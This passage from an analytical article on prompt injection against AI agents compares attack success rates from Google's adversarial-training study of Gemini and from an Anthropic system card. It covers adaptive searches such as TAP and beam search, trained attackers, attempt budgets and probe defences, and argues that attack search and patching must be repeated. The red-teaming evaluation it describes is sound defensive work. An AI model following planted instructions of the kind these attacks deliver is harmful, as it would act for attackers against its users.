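| Tool | Search | Gemini 2.0, undefended | Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
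| Email | Beam search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% (no success) |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six rows. The individual falls range from 5.4 to 98.6 points. Training almost eliminated attacks made of random tokens, even with the calendar tool, but protected much less against attacks in ordinary language.

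Gemini 2.5 appeared far more robust in a static test than in the adaptive ones. The static test used five tools absent from the training data and 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

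The gap between 18% and 94.6% arises mainly because TAP could search again, this time against the trained model. This is not the usual failure against an unseen attack, since TAP had supplied some of the training attacks and the static test also used unfamiliar tools. Even with the email tool, which the training data covered, the new search succeeded more than half the time. With the calendar tool, it found its best text in half as many queries as before.

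The table compares two different models, not Gemini 2.5 with and without adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly explains why attacks in ordinary language remained effective, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. The training may therefore have helped more than the table suggests, but confirming this would require comparing Gemini 2.5 with an otherwise identical model that lacked the training.

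The warning used to generate the safe responses was a strong defence by itself. In the calendar test, adding it to the prompt reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection in the combined system therefore came from a few lines of text that required no training. However, the warning is hard to use in a product because it forbids revealing private information, which users sometimes want an agent to share with someone they trust.

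### Success rates and attack budgets in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports how many attempts the attackers had in each setting. The table gives the results without safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection.

| Setting | Source of the attacks | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
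| Coding | Attacker trained on the test scenarios | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 |
| Coding | Stronger attacker trained on the test scenarios | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Computer use | Attacker optimised on the test scenarios | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 |
| Browser | Attacks found against the older Opus 4.7 | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 |

Anthropic calls the tests with trained attackers deliberately permissive, since real attackers risk detection with every attempt and rarely know the exact scenario. The attacks in the browser test are easier to resist because they were not adapted to the new model.

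The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts when the agent operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, ten would have been enough to pass 80%. Attacks must therefore have kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so a single average describes neither group well.

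The stronger coding attacker had trained longer and on more varied attacks. The security company Gray Swan developed both attackers. The next table compares them on the same 40 scenarios with the models' reasoning turned on. The last column shows results with probes added, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
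|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5 against the first attacker but less robust against the stronger one. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it had reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were in resistance to prompt injection. That may well be true of the attacks used at the time, but it was a poor guide to how the model would fare against a better-trained attacker.

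Most of these figures also describe more than one model. When a classifier detects a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity, it can send the request to an older model to answer. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks sent to Opus 4.8, because the classifier did not divide the requests at random. Sonnet 5 gives a clearer comparison, since no other model answered for it in the first test, and its rate still rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

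Static tests change too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results. On the enlarged benchmark, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for the strongest competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

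The headline in The Decoder referred to a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In the September browser test, attacks on Opus 5 worked in seven of 110 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards off, and in none with its strongest safeguards on. A protected product can therefore score zero even when the model inside it has weaknesses.

### Attacks that nobody has found

These reports show that developers can run the loop of attack and retraining on commercial agents, and that it finds failures people had missed. They give much less evidence of how much robustness the training adds. OpenAI changed the model and its surrounding safeguards in the same update. Anthropic tests each model with and without safeguards, which isolates their effect, but none of its tests includes a copy of the model that wasn't trained against prompt injection. An improvement from one model to the next could come from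 that training, from better general reasoning, or from a classifier that hands difficult requests to another model.

A failed search for attacks gives no sign of the ones it missed. With reasoning on, Sonnet 5 withstood all of the first attacker's attempts in 33 of the 40 coding scenarios, 6,600 attempts in total. The stronger attacker succeeded in 36 scenarios, which must include at least 29 of those 33.

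The software developer Willison (2026) made a similar point in June when discussing 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. He thinks the leading labs' training has made such attacks much harder, but sees "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. If the attempts were independent and all of one kind, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for that kind of attack.

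### Repeated patching and a single training run

A developer who trains once on attacks against the original model, as PIPETTE does, can plan the cost in advance and test the result thoroughly before release. But Google's results show that this protection can quickly become outdated, because a new search against the trained model found attacks unlike those in the old collection. A developer who repeats the process can train on those attacks in the next round, and can also respond to attacks from outside that no training run before release could have included.

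As with image classifiers, developers have to rerun old attacks after each update, even if they also run a new search. When Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three searches each, attacks optimised against the undefended model did better than new, adaptive ones in eight of the 24 cases. They suspect that some defences give the search misleading feedback while leaving the model vulnerable.

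Later rounds also cost more, and until a patch is ready, users remain exposed to any attack that an outsider finds first.

The number of remaining weaknesses also does not necessarily shrink with each patch. The theoretical limit on an attacker's total successes holds only within a fixed class of predictors, but companies replace their models several times a year and connect them to new tools. Each change can introduce weaknesses that earlier searches could not have found, so developers have to keep paying for attack searches as long as the agent is in use.
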